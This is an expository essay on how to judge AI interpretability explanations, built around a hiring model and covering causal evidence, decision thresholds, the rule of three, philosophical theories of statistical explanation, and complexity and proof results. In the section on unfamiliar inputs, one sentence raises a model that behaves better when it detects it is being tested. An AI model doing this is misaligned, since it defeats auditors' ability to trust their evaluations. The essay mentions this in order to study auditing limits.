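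The recruiter's row is incomplete because it covers only whether the explanation matches the model, and she wants to make better decisions. The framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes studies of what people understand. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, fill this gap by valuing an explanation according to how much it improves the expected result of a specified decision. They prove that an explanation computed from the application and the model's rating cannot help an ideal reasoner who already has both, because it contains no further information. It can only help people who don't make full use of the information they have. The recruiter's standard therefore depends partly on the recruiter, and somebody has to measure it by comparing real decisions made with and without the explanation.

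Before running such an experiment, Guo and colleagues would check how much the decision could be improved, because if the possible gain is close to zero, no explanation can help much. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary one scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5. They estimated that ideal use of the patient's data would raise the average score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what a doctor could score knowing only how common the disease was.

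### Why an edit needs harder questions

An explanation can answer one person's questions without error and still mislead another person. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contains a small example that also applies to hiring. Suppose two attention heads, A and B, each switch on when the applicant has a woman's name, and the model lowers the rating if either head is on. A common way to test a circuit is to switch off everything outside it and see whether the outputs stay the same. Head A alone, head B alone, and the two together all pass this test, so all three explanations have zero error.

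An auditor who only wants to predict ratings could use any of them. But if the engineer settles on A and disables it, B will keep lowering women's ratings. Preferring simpler explanations will not prevent this mistake, because A and B are equally simple.

She also needs to ask what happens when she switches on one head at a time. When she switches on A for a man's application, his rating falls, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts no change. The same test on B rules out the explanation that mentions only A, so the explanation that mentions both is the one left. We know in advance which interventions will distinguish the explanations in this example, but finding such interventions in a large network, where a second pathway may operate only on some inputs, is an unsolved problem.

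### Matching the claim to the evidence

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the questions by the kind of evidence they require, using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder for causal claims. Its running example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

Observational evidence comes from watching the model without changing it. A successful probe shows that refusal is decodable at some layer, but not that the layer computes it. Interventional evidence, for instance from patching, can show that changing the activations changes how often the model refuses under the conditions tested. It does not show that the researcher has found the only mechanism, or that the result will hold for new kinds of attack. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, for example that a certain change would have made the model refuse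 a prompt it complied with. It does not establish what would happen on other prompts.

Observational evidence is enough for the auditor to report that women get lower ratings. To say that the applicant's sex lowers the ratings, she has to intervene, but she can do this by changing the names on the applications, without looking inside the network. The engineer has to intervene on the component she plans to edit. The recruiter's question is counterfactual, since she wants to know why this application got a 4.

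If a network runs without random sampling, we can find out how changing one activation would have affected an application's rating by making the change and running the application again. Joshi and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about such networks when they consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, on the grounds that these claims require a model of what would have stayed the same. Their doubt is more justified when the claim is about a concept. To find out what would have happened if the model had not taken the applicant for a woman, we have to know which activations represent her as a woman, and two reasonable ways of changing them may give different ratings.

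Some purposes may also require researchers to separate features more precisely than others. Joshi and colleagues propose that a classifier needs the least precision, because a straight boundary can still separate the two classes after the features are mixed in a reversible linear way. Steering a model requires the right group of related features, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual feature. Suppose the engineer has found two directions that each mix "female" with "recent graduate". She can use them together to detect women's applications, but deleting one will also change how the model treats graduates.

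Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often researchers claim more than their evidence supports. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method justified. A typical case was a paper that found a circuit by patching and called it "the circuit". The figure fell to 47% when they excused such conventional phrases. Language models did most of the classifying and agreed only moderately about how strong each claim was. The study measured wording, not whether the findings were true, and Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite it as evidence that the field's results are unreliable.

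### When to act on an explanation

Even with the right questions and the right kind of evidence, the engineer will rarely be certain of her explanation. How confident she needs to be depends on what she stands to gain and lose. Suppose that acting on the explanation brings a benefit B if it is right and a cost C if it is wrong, both compared with doing nothing. If the probability that it is right is p, acting brings on average

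pB − (1 − p)C.

This is positive when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that she should act when

p > C/(B + C).

Doctors have long had the same rule. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive it for a doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease. Here B is the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and C is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* illustrates how much the threshold can vary. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

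Now suppose the engineer wants to disable the two heads in a test copy of the model. If her explanation is right, she saves a day's work, and if it is wrong, she loses a day and restores the old weights. B equals C, so she should go ahead if p is above 0.5.

Publishing the model's weights is different because the company can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Suppose the case for publishing depends on an explanation of why the model no longer discriminates, and that publishing would bring a benefit of B if the explanation is right but do 999B of harm if it's wrong. The company then needs confidence above 999B/(B + 999B), or 0.999, to justify publishing. At 99% confidence, publishing would yield 0.99B − 0.01 × 999B, an average loss of 9B.

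The p in this rule is the probability that the explanation is right, and it is easily confused with the p-value from a statistical test. Bordt and colleagues point out that a p-value is the probability of getting results at least this extreme if there were no effect. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 heads respond to names, and the engineer's test detects 80% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 80 heads correctly and 45 wrongly, so a flagged head has a 64% chance of responding to names, even though the test used the usual 5% cut-off. That is high enough for the reversible edit but far too low for publication.

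The engineer can also run another experiment before deciding, although the rule assumes that no further test is available. At 64% confidence, making the edit gains her 0.64B − 0.36B, or 0.28B, on average. If an experiment could show for certain whether the explanation was right, she would edit only when it was, and would gain 0.64B on average. That is 0.36B more, so the experiment is worth up to 0.36B. But an experiment that could only move her confidence to between 55% and 75% would be worth nothing for this decision, because she would make the edit anyway.

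### What a clean test run rules out

Confidence in an explanation often comes from testing it on many inputs and finding no exceptions. Suppose an explanation implies that a change of name never lowers a rating, and the auditor finds no failures in 3,000 random tests. If the true failure rate were r, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − r)^3000, which is about 5% when r is 0.1%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%.

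That still allows 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. More generally, n tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody in a trial had. To show that failures happen less than once in a million uses, the auditor would need about 3 million clean tests. The need for so many tests is one reason why researchers look for proofs about rare events, or for ways to estimate their probability from a network's structure.

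The limit covers only failures that the tests could detect. When a study reports that a treatment had no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the auditor recorded only who got an interview, she would miss every rating that fell from 9 to 7.

### Averages, groups and worst cases

Suppose the company says the model rates applicants on their experience and qualifications alone, and this explanation correctly predicts 99% of ratings. Among 10,000 applications, there are 100 exceptions. They might be scattered at random, in which case a group of 100 applicants would contain about one. Or they might be the 100 applicants who went to historically Black colleges. The explanation is right 99% of the time in both cases, but in the second it is wrong about every applicant from those colleges.

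Random testing is poor at revealing this. Of 3,000 random tests, only about 30 would involve that group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which is about drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies within subgroups, so 30 tests without a failure would only put an upper bound of about 10% on the group's failure rate. To lower that bound to 0.1%, the auditor would need 3,000 failure-free tests on the group, or about 300,000 random ones.

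The auditor should therefore require the average error to be below some limit within every group on her list, not just overall. A worst-case guarantee is stricter and requires the error to be below the limit on every input. The formula for L(e) does not directly express either standard, because it takes one average over all the questions. A subgroup standard needs a separate average for each group, and a worst-case standard needs the maximum error over all inputs.

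A stricter limit on the average error rate is a poor way to protect small groups or prevent rare disasters. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% in any group that makes up 1% of applicants would require an overall error rate of at most 0.01%. Almost no limit on the average would protect against one disastrous input among 10 million.

So different purposes require different kinds of standard, as well as stricter or looser ones. An average is often enough for the engineer's trial edit, since she can see what goes wrong and undo it. The auditor needs a standard for each group. The company may need a worst-case guarantee before it publishes the weights, because attackers can then search for inputs that make the model fail.

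### Unknown costs and unfamiliar inputs

These calculations assume that people know the costs and that the test inputs occur as often in testing as they will in use.

A rough estimate of the harm from being wrong is often enough. If that harm is between 5 and 20 times the benefit of being right, the threshold lies between 0.83 and 0.95. An explanation with a probability of 0.97 passes and one with 0.7 fails, wherever the threshold falls in that range. Guo and colleagues describe a more systematic version, in which researchers look for an explanation that is at least as informative as the alternatives for every decision in a class.

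People can also weigh the harms differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor to their model for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. With the rating tool, the company gets most of the benefit and the applicants bear most of the harm. If the company considers B and C equal, its threshold is 0.5. An applicant who considers C to be nine times B would set the threshold at 0.9. The formula doesn't determine which of them should choose the numbers.

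A mismatch between testing and use is harder to deal with. If no input is more than 50 times as common in use as in testing, a 0.1% limit on the failure rate in testing becomes a 5% limit in use, which is a much weaker guarantee. But the auditor often can't quantify the mismatch. The racial gap that Karvonen and Marks measured grew sharply once the prompts described a real company, and an auditor who had tested only the simple prompts would have had no reason to expect this. A model that behaves better when it detects a test creates the same problem, and more tests of the same kind would not solve it.

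## Whether a probabilistic account explains at all

All these calculations depend on the assumption that a statement with exceptions can explain something. Suppose the recruiter asks why an application got a 4 when it needed a 6 for an interview. A colleague answers that the applicant has no sales experience, and that the model rates 80% of such applications below 6. But the other 20% also came from applicants without sales experience, and the model rated them 6 or higher. It isn't obvious whether the colleague has explained the rating or only reported what usually happens.

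Philosophers of science have argued over such cases since the 1960s, and their main theories disagree. To compare them, imagine that the model has rated 1,000 applications for one vacancy, without random sampling:

| Applicants | Number | Rated below 6 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have sales experience | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| No sales experience, but have managed a shop | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Neither | 500 | 450 | 90% |
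| All | 1,000 | 560 | 56% |

The claim to test is that this application got less than a 6 because the applicant has no sales experience.

### Showing that the outcome was likely

Carl Hempel thought that to explain an event is to show that people should have expected it. In the deductive-nomological model, which he published with Paul Oppenheim in 1948, an explanation is an argument whose conclusion is that the event happened. The premises must be true and include a law of nature that the argument needs, and the conclusion must follow from them with certainty. For example, a crystal of rock salt turned a flame yellow because it is a sodium salt, and all sodium salts turn flames yellow.

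The colleague's answer fails this test because 120 applicants without sales experience got at least a 6. The weights and the text of the application together do entail the rating of 4, but sales experience appears nowhere in that arithmetic.

Hempel knew that scientists often rely on generalisations with exceptions. In *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), he gave these a model of their own, the inductive-statistical model. His standard example is a patient, John Jones, who recovered quickly from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin, and almost all such infections clear up quickly after penicillin. The argument has the form

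P(G | F) = r, and x is F, so x is G,

where the premises support the conclusion only with probability r.

Hempel required r to be high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives 0.5 as an example of a cutoff, below which the explanation fails even if Jones recovers. Mellor defended a similar limit in 1976, arguing that we have not explained a smoker's cancer well if its probability, given the smoking and everything else relevant, is below one half.

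A high probability is not enough, because Jones might have a strain that resists penicillin. Then one true generalisation makes his recovery probable and another makes it improbable. Hempel dealt with this in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) by adding the requirement of maximal specificity. If our other knowledge places Jones in a narrower class with a different probability of recovery, we have to use the probability for that class.

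On this account, whether the colleague's answer is acceptable depends partly on what the recruiter knows. The model rated 480 of the 600 applicants without sales experience below 6, so the answer is acceptable if the recruiter knows nothing else relevant about the applicant. If the recruiter also knows that the applicant has managed a shop, the answer fails, because the model rated only 30% of such applicants below 6. If the recruiter knows that the applicant hasn't managed a shop, the answer is still acceptable, but the colleague has to cite 90% instead of 80%.

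### Vitamin C and syphilis

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, argued against the idea that explaining an event means showing that it was likely. If Jones recovered from a cold within a week of taking vitamin C, we could argue that this was likely because almost all colds clear up within a week of taking it. This argument has the same form as the one about penicillin, but almost all colds clear up within a week anyway, so the vitamin C explains nothing. Deductive arguments have the same problem. A man who takes his wife's birth control pills will certainly not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

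Maximal specificity does not exclude these cases, since people who take vitamin C are already in a narrow enough class. The company that sells the rating tool could exploit this. Even if the file format had no effect on ratings, the company could explain a low rating by saying that the applicant has no sales experience, has never managed a shop and sent a PDF, and that the model rates 90% of such applications below 6. This explanation would be true and would satisfy Hempel's requirements.

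Other examples suggest that the probability doesn't need to be high. Paresis is a late stage of syphilis that develops only in people with untreated latent syphilis, and only in a small percentage of them. A doctor who explains a patient's paresis by his syphilis seems to have said something correct and informative, even though she could not have predicted that he would develop paresis.

One could defend Hempel by pointing out that buying a lottery ticket is also necessary for winning, and we don't usually say that it explains the win. In van Fraassen's terms, syphilis explains why this patient has paresis in contrast to his healthy neighbour, but not in contrast to the many people with untreated syphilis who never develop it.

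### Factors that change the probability

Salmon concluded that an explanation has to cite what makes a difference to the probability, whether or not the result is high. In his statistical-relevance model, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B within a class A if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

To explain why a member of class A has property B, we give the overall probability of B in A, divide A into groups by every relevant factor and no irrelevant ones, and give the probability of B in each group. We then say which group the member belongs to. Each group must be homogeneous, meaning that no relevant factor divides it further.

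If sales experience and shop management were the only relevant factors, such an explanation would consist of the table above and the fact that the recruiter's applicant is in the group with neither. It would leave out the PDF, because dividing the groups by file format would not change the rates. The colleague's claim is roughly right but incomplete, because the effect of missing sales experience depends on whether the applicant has managed a shop.

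Many people find it hard to accept that, on Salmon's account, a fact can explain an outcome that it made less likely. Salmon imagines a game with two biased pennies, used equally often, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The overall probability of heads is therefore 0.5. If a toss with the second penny lands heads, Salmon says that citing this penny explains the result, although it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1. Improbable things sometimes happen, and in his view we can't explain them by pretending that they were probable. Similarly, the table would explain why the model gave a low rating to someone with sales experience, although the probability of a low rating was 20% for people with such experience and 56% overall. The same facts would also have explained a high rating for her.

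Salmon also tried to distinguish causes from symptoms using statistics alone. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable, but once we know the air pressure has dropped over a wide area, the barometer reading doesn't change that probability any further. The pressure "screens off" the barometer, so the barometer no longer counts as explanatory. An auditor can apply the same test to career breaks, which screen off sex if women and men with the same career breaks get the same ratings.

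The test can't always identify causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if A causes B and B causes C, the statistics can be the same as if B caused both A and C. Suppose the activations of two attention heads both correlate with low ratings, and the second head screens off the first. The first may affect the rating through the second, or it may have no effect on the rating. The engineer can find out by patching the first head. Salmon later gave up trying to define explanation purely statistically and turned to physical causal processes.

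### A mechanism that yields the probability

*A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (Railton, 1978) keeps Hempel's deductive argument but changes its conclusion. On Railton's account, a probabilistic explanation describes the chance mechanism that produced an event and doesn't have to show that we should have expected it.

Physical theory gives a single uranium-238 nucleus a probability of 1 − e^(−λt) of decaying within a time t, where λ is a constant for that kind of nucleus. For one minute, this is about 3 in 10^16. The theory also describes the mechanism, in which a particle inside the nucleus strikes a barrier about 10^21 times a second and has a tiny chance of getting through each time. From this we can deduce with certainty that the nucleus had that probability of decaying. We then add that it did decay. The argument doesn't make the decay itself likely, and Railton's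 view is that it shouldn't.

In the hiring case, suppose the software draws each rating at random according to the probabilities in the model's last layer. For this application they are 70% for a 4, 20% for a 5 and 10% for a 6. The engineer would have to trace how the missing sales experience leads, through the network, to these probabilities. She could then say that the application had a 90% chance of a rating below 6, and that it got a 4. Her explanation would be just as good if it had got a 6.

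Railton's model applies only to objective chances, which exist in the physical world regardless of what anyone knows. Ordinary software generates its "random" numbers deterministically, so even this example may not qualify. Without random sampling, each application's probability of getting a 4 is either 0 or 1, so there is clearly no chance involved.

### Probabilities in a deterministic network

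The main objection to probabilistic explanations of networks is that if the weights and the application determine the rating, a figure of 90% seems to measure only our ignorance. Someone who knew enough could always divide the 500 applicants further, into 450 whom the model certainly rates below 6 and 50 whom it certainly doesn't.

Salmon calls a class "epistemically homogeneous" if we suspect that a further division exists but don't know how to make it, and "practically homogeneous" if we know how but it is too much trouble. His example of the second is a coin toss, whose result we could in principle calculate from how someone throws the coin. Any group of applications with a rate between 0 and 1 is at best homogeneous in one of these weaker senses.

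His measure of how mixed a class is can show how much the table leaves out. We replace each applicant's result with the rate for her group, average the squared differences from the overall rate, and multiply by 4:

4 × (0.4 × 0.36² + 0.1 × 0.26² + 0.5 × 0.34²) ≈ 0.47.

If the two factors in the table divided the applications completely into certain successes and certain failures, the result would be 4 × 0.56 × 0.44, or about 0.99. They therefore account for a little under half of the variation in who gets a low rating, and other facts about the applications account for the rest.

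Physicists answer the charge that probability only reflects ignorance with the example of a gas. In classical physics every molecule follows a definite path, but we still use probability to explain why the gas fills its container. If each of 100 molecules is equally likely to be in either half, the probability that all of them are in the left half is 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30. The gas spreads out because nearly all the possible arrangements of its molecules lead to an even spread. A complete list of positions and velocities would let us predict what this gas will do, but we could not learn from it that almost any other arrangement would have ended the same way.

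That proportion is a fact about the arrangements and the laws of motion, and it would be the same even if somebody knew the position of every molecule. Likewise, the 90% is a fact about 500 applications and what the network does with them, regardless of what the recruiter knows about any one application.

The comparison with gases has limits. Exceptions in a gas are rare enough to ignore, whereas 1 in 10 applicants in the third group got at least a 6. Physicists also need a reason to count the arrangements one way rather than another. The engineer can count real applications instead, but her figure may be wrong for another employer.

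A second reply is that a coarser description can capture something that an exact one misses. The 450 low ratings in the third group came from 450 different sets of activations, and a full calculation for each would not reveal what the applications have in common. Social scientists often explain things this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that statistical models of juvenile delinquency don't assume that delinquency is truly random. Standard causal models use deterministic equations, with an "error term" for whatever the equations leave out.

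These replies work well for patterns but less well for single cases. The auditor wants to know why a group gets low ratings, and a difference in rates can be part of a true answer even though the network is deterministic. The recruiter wants to know why one application got a low rating. That rating might be due to spelling mistakes that would have kept it low even with sales experience, in which case the colleague's claim is false, despite the 90%. Because the network is deterministic, she can test this by adding sales experience to the application and running it again. The rate gives her a good reason to try that change first.

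### Whether the standard theories apply to networks

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are already explainable by the ordinary standards of science. They take a network that classifies the density of breast tissue in mammograms and apply four theories of explanation to it: Hempel's two models, Salmon's later causal model, and the "new mechanist" view that an explanation describes parts and their activities.

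Their deductive explanation of one classification lists every weight, the input values and the rule that the network picks the most probable class. Their inductive-statistical explanation instead accounts for the network's accuracy, measured as its 87% agreement with expert assessments in a two-way test, by describing how developers trained the network and what data they used. The two causal explanations describe how signals pass between nodes and layers.

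They also argue that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it becomes. If a conclusion follows from ten premises, and we replace one premise with a thousand others that entail it, the conclusion still follows. The explanation becomes harder to understand, and understanding depends on the person as well as the explanation. They therefore define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that somebody finds easier to understand. Similarly, they argue that if a new fact lowers the probability of the outcome, the explanation becomes less successful but is still an explanation. On this point they are closer to Salmon than to Hempel.

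In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez rejects all four applications. He says that Hempel's laws have to be general, and a list of weights is a series of particular facts about one artefact. He also thinks nobody can verify the list, because many different settings of the weights would perform equally well. He considers talk of causes in a network a mere analogy, since the process is mathematical.

Páez's argument about verification confuses whether training data determine a network's weights with whether anyone can know those weights. The data may not determine them, but a developer with the finished network can read them from a file, so only an outsider without access has the problem he describes. His argument about causes is also doubtful, because a running network is a physical process, and engineers can change an activation and watch the output change. He suggests that a theory of explanation based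 on such "what if" questions would have suited networks better. Erasmus and colleagues set that theory aside because it includes pragmatic criteria, such as whether an explanation is deeper or more satisfying.

Páez is more convincing on the inductive-statistical model. A trained network does not behave randomly, so its weights can't supply a statistical law. (He called many deep networks stochastic in an earlier paper, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, but the randomness he cites there is in the selection of data, training and evaluation.) Knowing only that a network is usually right doesn't tell us how it reached a particular answer. Erasmus and colleagues avoided Hempel's question about single events by switching to accuracy. Páez also objects that the relevant features are hard to identify. This is a serious problem for images but less so for job applications,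 where anyone can see whether an applicant lists sales experience.

Even if Erasmus and colleagues are right, their result doesn't help the recruiter much. A list of billions of weights is no simpler than the network, so she needs what they call an interpretation. Páez thinks we should then stop requiring explanations to be true. He quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a simplified explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the network perfectly would be the network. But her argument applies only to a simplified explanation meant to give the network's output for every input. For example, "The model rates 90% of these applications below 6" is far simpler than the network and can be exactly true.

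### What people want from an explanation

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He found that people usually ask why one thing happened and not another, choose one or two causes from many, and care less about probabilities than about causes. A statistical generalisation tends not to satisfy them unless someone also explains why it holds.

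Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, doubts that all explanations are contrastive. An applicant can ask why she got a prediction without having any alternative in mind. He also considers statistical explanations a legitimate kind of non-causal explanation.

Miller's finding is a good reason not to give the recruiter a bare percentage. If she is told only that the model rates 90% of such applications below 6, she still doesn't know what about them lowers the rating. The finding is not a reason to avoid causal claims that hold only in most cases, such as "adding sales experience usually raises the rating to at least 6", which contains both a cause and a contrast. The auditor can also still use probabilities to state how often an explanation fails, since she needs that figure whether or not anyone finds it satisfying.

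## Mathematical results on explanations that may err

Mathematicians have found that an explanation that only has to be right most of the time is often shorter than one that must always be right, but often no easier to find. Others have tried to turn explanations of whole networks into proofs, and their main difficulty is that small gaps in an explanation add up.

### Reasons for a single decision

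Suppose a hiring tool reads seven yes/no facts about each applicant: whether she has sales experience, and whether she has each of six other strengths, such as a degree or a good reference. It invites everyone with sales experience, and anyone else who has at least five of the six other strengths. The recruiter wants to explain why the tool rejected an applicant who has none of the seven.

She could list all seven facts, but three are enough. An applicant who has no sales experience and lacks two of the other strengths can have at most four of the six, so the tool will reject her whatever the rest of her application contains. Computer scientists call such a set of facts a sufficient reason. If f(x) is the tool's decision on application x, a set S of facts about x is a sufficient reason when

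f(z) = f(x) for every application z that agrees with x on S.

A probabilistic sufficient reason has to settle the decision only with probability at least 1 − δ:

P(f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S) ≥ 1 − δ.

Suppose that each fact outside S is equally likely to be true or false, independently of the others. If the recruiter mentions only the missing sales experience, the six other strengths can occur in 64 equally likely combinations. Seven of these contain at least five strengths, so the tool rejects the applicant in 57 cases out of 64. The other rows of this table come from the same kind of count:

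| Facts in the reason | Probability of rejection |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| No sales experience | 89% |
| No sales experience, one other strength missing | 97% |
| No sales experience, two other strengths missing | 100% |

A recruiter who can accept an 11% error rate needs one fact instead of three, and the reduction can be much larger in other cases. In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021), Blanc, Lange and Tan point out that a decision can have a single-feature reason with a 1% error rate even when the only exact reason is the complete list of features. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) similarly reports that giving up even a little certainty made explanations of a handwritten-digit classifier much simpler on 50 images.

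An exact reason is a worst-case guarantee, so the recruiter doesn't need to know how common each strength is. A probabilistic reason gives a frequency on a stated input distribution, and that frequency can change a lot when the distribution does. If each of the six strengths occurs in 80% of applicants, still independently, about 66% of applicants have at least five. For the same tool and applicant, the missing sales experience then leads to rejection only about 34% of the time.

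### Why a shorter reason can be harder to find

A simple method for shortening an exact reason starts with all the facts and tries deleting each in turn, putting it back if the remaining facts no longer settle the decision. At the end, every remaining fact is necessary. This works because adding facts to an exact reason never spoils it, so if some smaller subset is enough, we can reach one by deleting facts one at a time.

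Adding a fact to a probabilistic reason can lower the probability. The hiring model in the previous section rated 80% of applicants without sales experience below 6, but only 30% of those among them who had managed a shop. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this makes the deletion method fail. In hiring terms, suppose a tool reads three facts about each applicant. It rejects applicants for whom exactly two are true and invites everyone else, including an applicant for whom all three are true. The recruiter wants a reason that holds with at least 60% probability.

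The tool invites applicants in five of the eight possible combinations, or 62.5%. The shortest acceptable reason therefore contains no facts at all, and amounts to saying that the tool invites most people. The deletion method never finds this reason. If the recruiter deletes any one of the three facts, the probability falls from 100% to 50%, because the deleted fact might be false and the applicant would then have exactly two. She has to put each fact back, so she ends up with all three.

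Building a reason by adding one feature at a time can fail too. Suppose a model takes 100 yes/no features and accepts an application only if its language, English or French, matches that of the advertisement. Knowing either language alone leaves the probability of acceptance at 50%, as does knowing any of the other 98 features. A search that always adds the most helpful feature therefore can't distinguish the two relevant features from the rest, and may add dozens of irrelevant ones before it finds the relevant pair. Blanc and colleagues say that a popular method of this kind, known as anchors, can return nearly all of a model's features even when the model's exact reasons contain only two features on average.

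A better method might avoid these traps, but any fast method has limits. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) study Boolean circuits, a special case of neural networks built from simple logical operations such as AND and OR. They ask whether a given decision has a reason with at most k features that holds with a given probability. They prove that this problem is among the hardest in the class NP^PP, which they describe as beyond the scope of conventional computing.

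The problem is hard for two separate reasons. There are too many candidates, since 100 features contain about 75 million sets of five. And to find the exact probability for just one set, we have to count over every way of filling in the other 95 features.

The counting matters less in practice, because we can estimate the probability by sampling. Wäldchen and colleagues allow for this by requiring an algorithm only to distinguish reasons that reach the target from reasons that clearly miss it. Finding a short reason is still hard. Unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve), no fast algorithm can guarantee a reason within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest, where d is the number of features and α is any number above zero. Listing all d features is always within a factor of d, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better result than listing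 them all.

Finding a small reason that may err is hard even for a decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes/no questions that ends in a decision. People often recommend trees because they are easy to interpret. For a tree, the deletion method quickly finds an exact reason from which nothing more can be removed. Arenas and colleagues prove that once the reason may err, no fast method can always find one from which nothing more can be removed, unless P = NP. Finding the shortest reason is hard for trees whether or not it may err, and *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that getting close to the shortest probabilistic reason is as hard for trees as for circuits.

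### What the hardness results leave open

These theorems are about the worst case, and real models may be easier. Arenas and colleagues found that SAT solvers, which are programs for solving logical puzzles, could handle practical examples. They also proved that the deletion method works for monotone trees, in which changing a fact from false to true can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. The tool with seven facts is monotone because an extra strength never hurts an applicant. The tool with three facts is not, because an applicant with one true fact loses her invitation if a second becomes true.

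Blanc and colleagues avoid the hardness results by relaxing two requirements. Their algorithm can fail on a small share of inputs, and they compare the length of its reasons with the average length of the model's exact reasons, rather than with the shortest reason for each decision. Under these weaker requirements, the algorithm runs fast on any model with yes/no features and uses only the model's outputs.

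The algorithm finds the path that this application would take through an imaginary decision tree that closely imitates the model. The whole tree may be far too big to draw, since one with twenty questions on each path can have over a million endings, but explaining one decision requires only one path. The algorithm builds that path one question at a time, always picking the feature that, once fixed, makes the model's answer most stable when the other features change at random. In the example with two languages, the first feature it picks is relevant, because fixing one language leaves an answer that depends on only one other feature. The features on the path are the proposed reason. The algorithm then tests this reason on random inputs that have the same values for those features, and returns nothing if the error rate is too high.

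This seems close to what a recruiter would want, since she needs a short reason she can check and has little use for a proof that no shorter one exists. But the length the guarantee permits can grow quickly as she asks for fewer errors, and if the model's exact reasons are long on average, the algorithm's may be long too. Blanc and colleagues also assume that every combination of features is equally likely. For a written application, this would mean replacing words at random, which produces mostly nonsense, and a reason that holds for 95% of nonsense applications is little evidence that it holds for real ones.

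Sufficient reasons also don't describe the mechanism. The engineer could have a perfect list of the facts that determine a decision and still not know which part of the network to edit.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

An auditor may prefer a statement about the whole model to a separate reason for every decision. Testing the model on a random sample leaves most inputs untried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use explanations of a network's mechanism to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all its inputs.

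Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks started from different random points, and on average they were right on 99.92% of inputs. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all. Doing so proves how accurate a network is, but the proof is very long, and the number of inputs grows 64-fold with each number added to the list.

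The researchers then looked for a mechanism and found that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers has little effect.

Some of this knowledge lets Gross and colleagues skip most of the inputs. For example, they can prove from how these networks combine their inputs that a network gets the list 7, 12, 50, 30 right if it gets two simpler families of lists right. One family uses only the numbers 50, 30 and 7, and the other uses only 50, 30 and 12. Every list in both families has 50 as its largest number and 30 in last place. So they need to check only lists with at most three different numbers. Proofs that use the full explanation are shorter still, because they treat many of the smaller numbers as a group.

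| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees, on average | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The shorter proofs guarantee less. The second is about four million times shorter than the first, but it proves only that the network fails on fewer than 800,000 inputs, while the true number is closer to 13,000. The researchers tried 102 ways of constructing a proof and found the same trade-off between a proof's length and the strength of its guarantee.

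Compact proofs lose accuracy because they must account for whatever the explanation leaves out. An ordinary ablation sets the unexplained parts to zero or an average, but a proof has to assume they take the values that would do the most damage. A more faithful explanation leaves less room for damage, and Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading explanations because a vague or wrong explanation will produce a long proof or a weak guarantee.

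The auditor still gets a frequency on a stated distribution, here one where all lists are equally likely. But there is no risk of an unlucky sample, because the proof covers every input. The proof in the second row also certifies individual lists, giving a worst-case guarantee for those lists. To get anything similar for the rating tool, the auditor would first have to define exactly what counts as a correct rating.

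### How small errors add up

Assuming maximum damage can be far too pessimistic. Suppose two parts of a network both respond to the same number. When the number is small, the first part lowers a score by 5 and the second raises it by 5, and when the number is large they do the reverse. Together they never change the score. But a proof that bounds each part's effect separately must allow for both lowering the score at once, for a total fall of 10.

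If researchers understand how the two parts are related, they can correct for this by treating the shared portion only once. Gross and colleagues use such a technique. When they left it out of the proof in the last row of the table, the guarantee fell from 70% to 35%.

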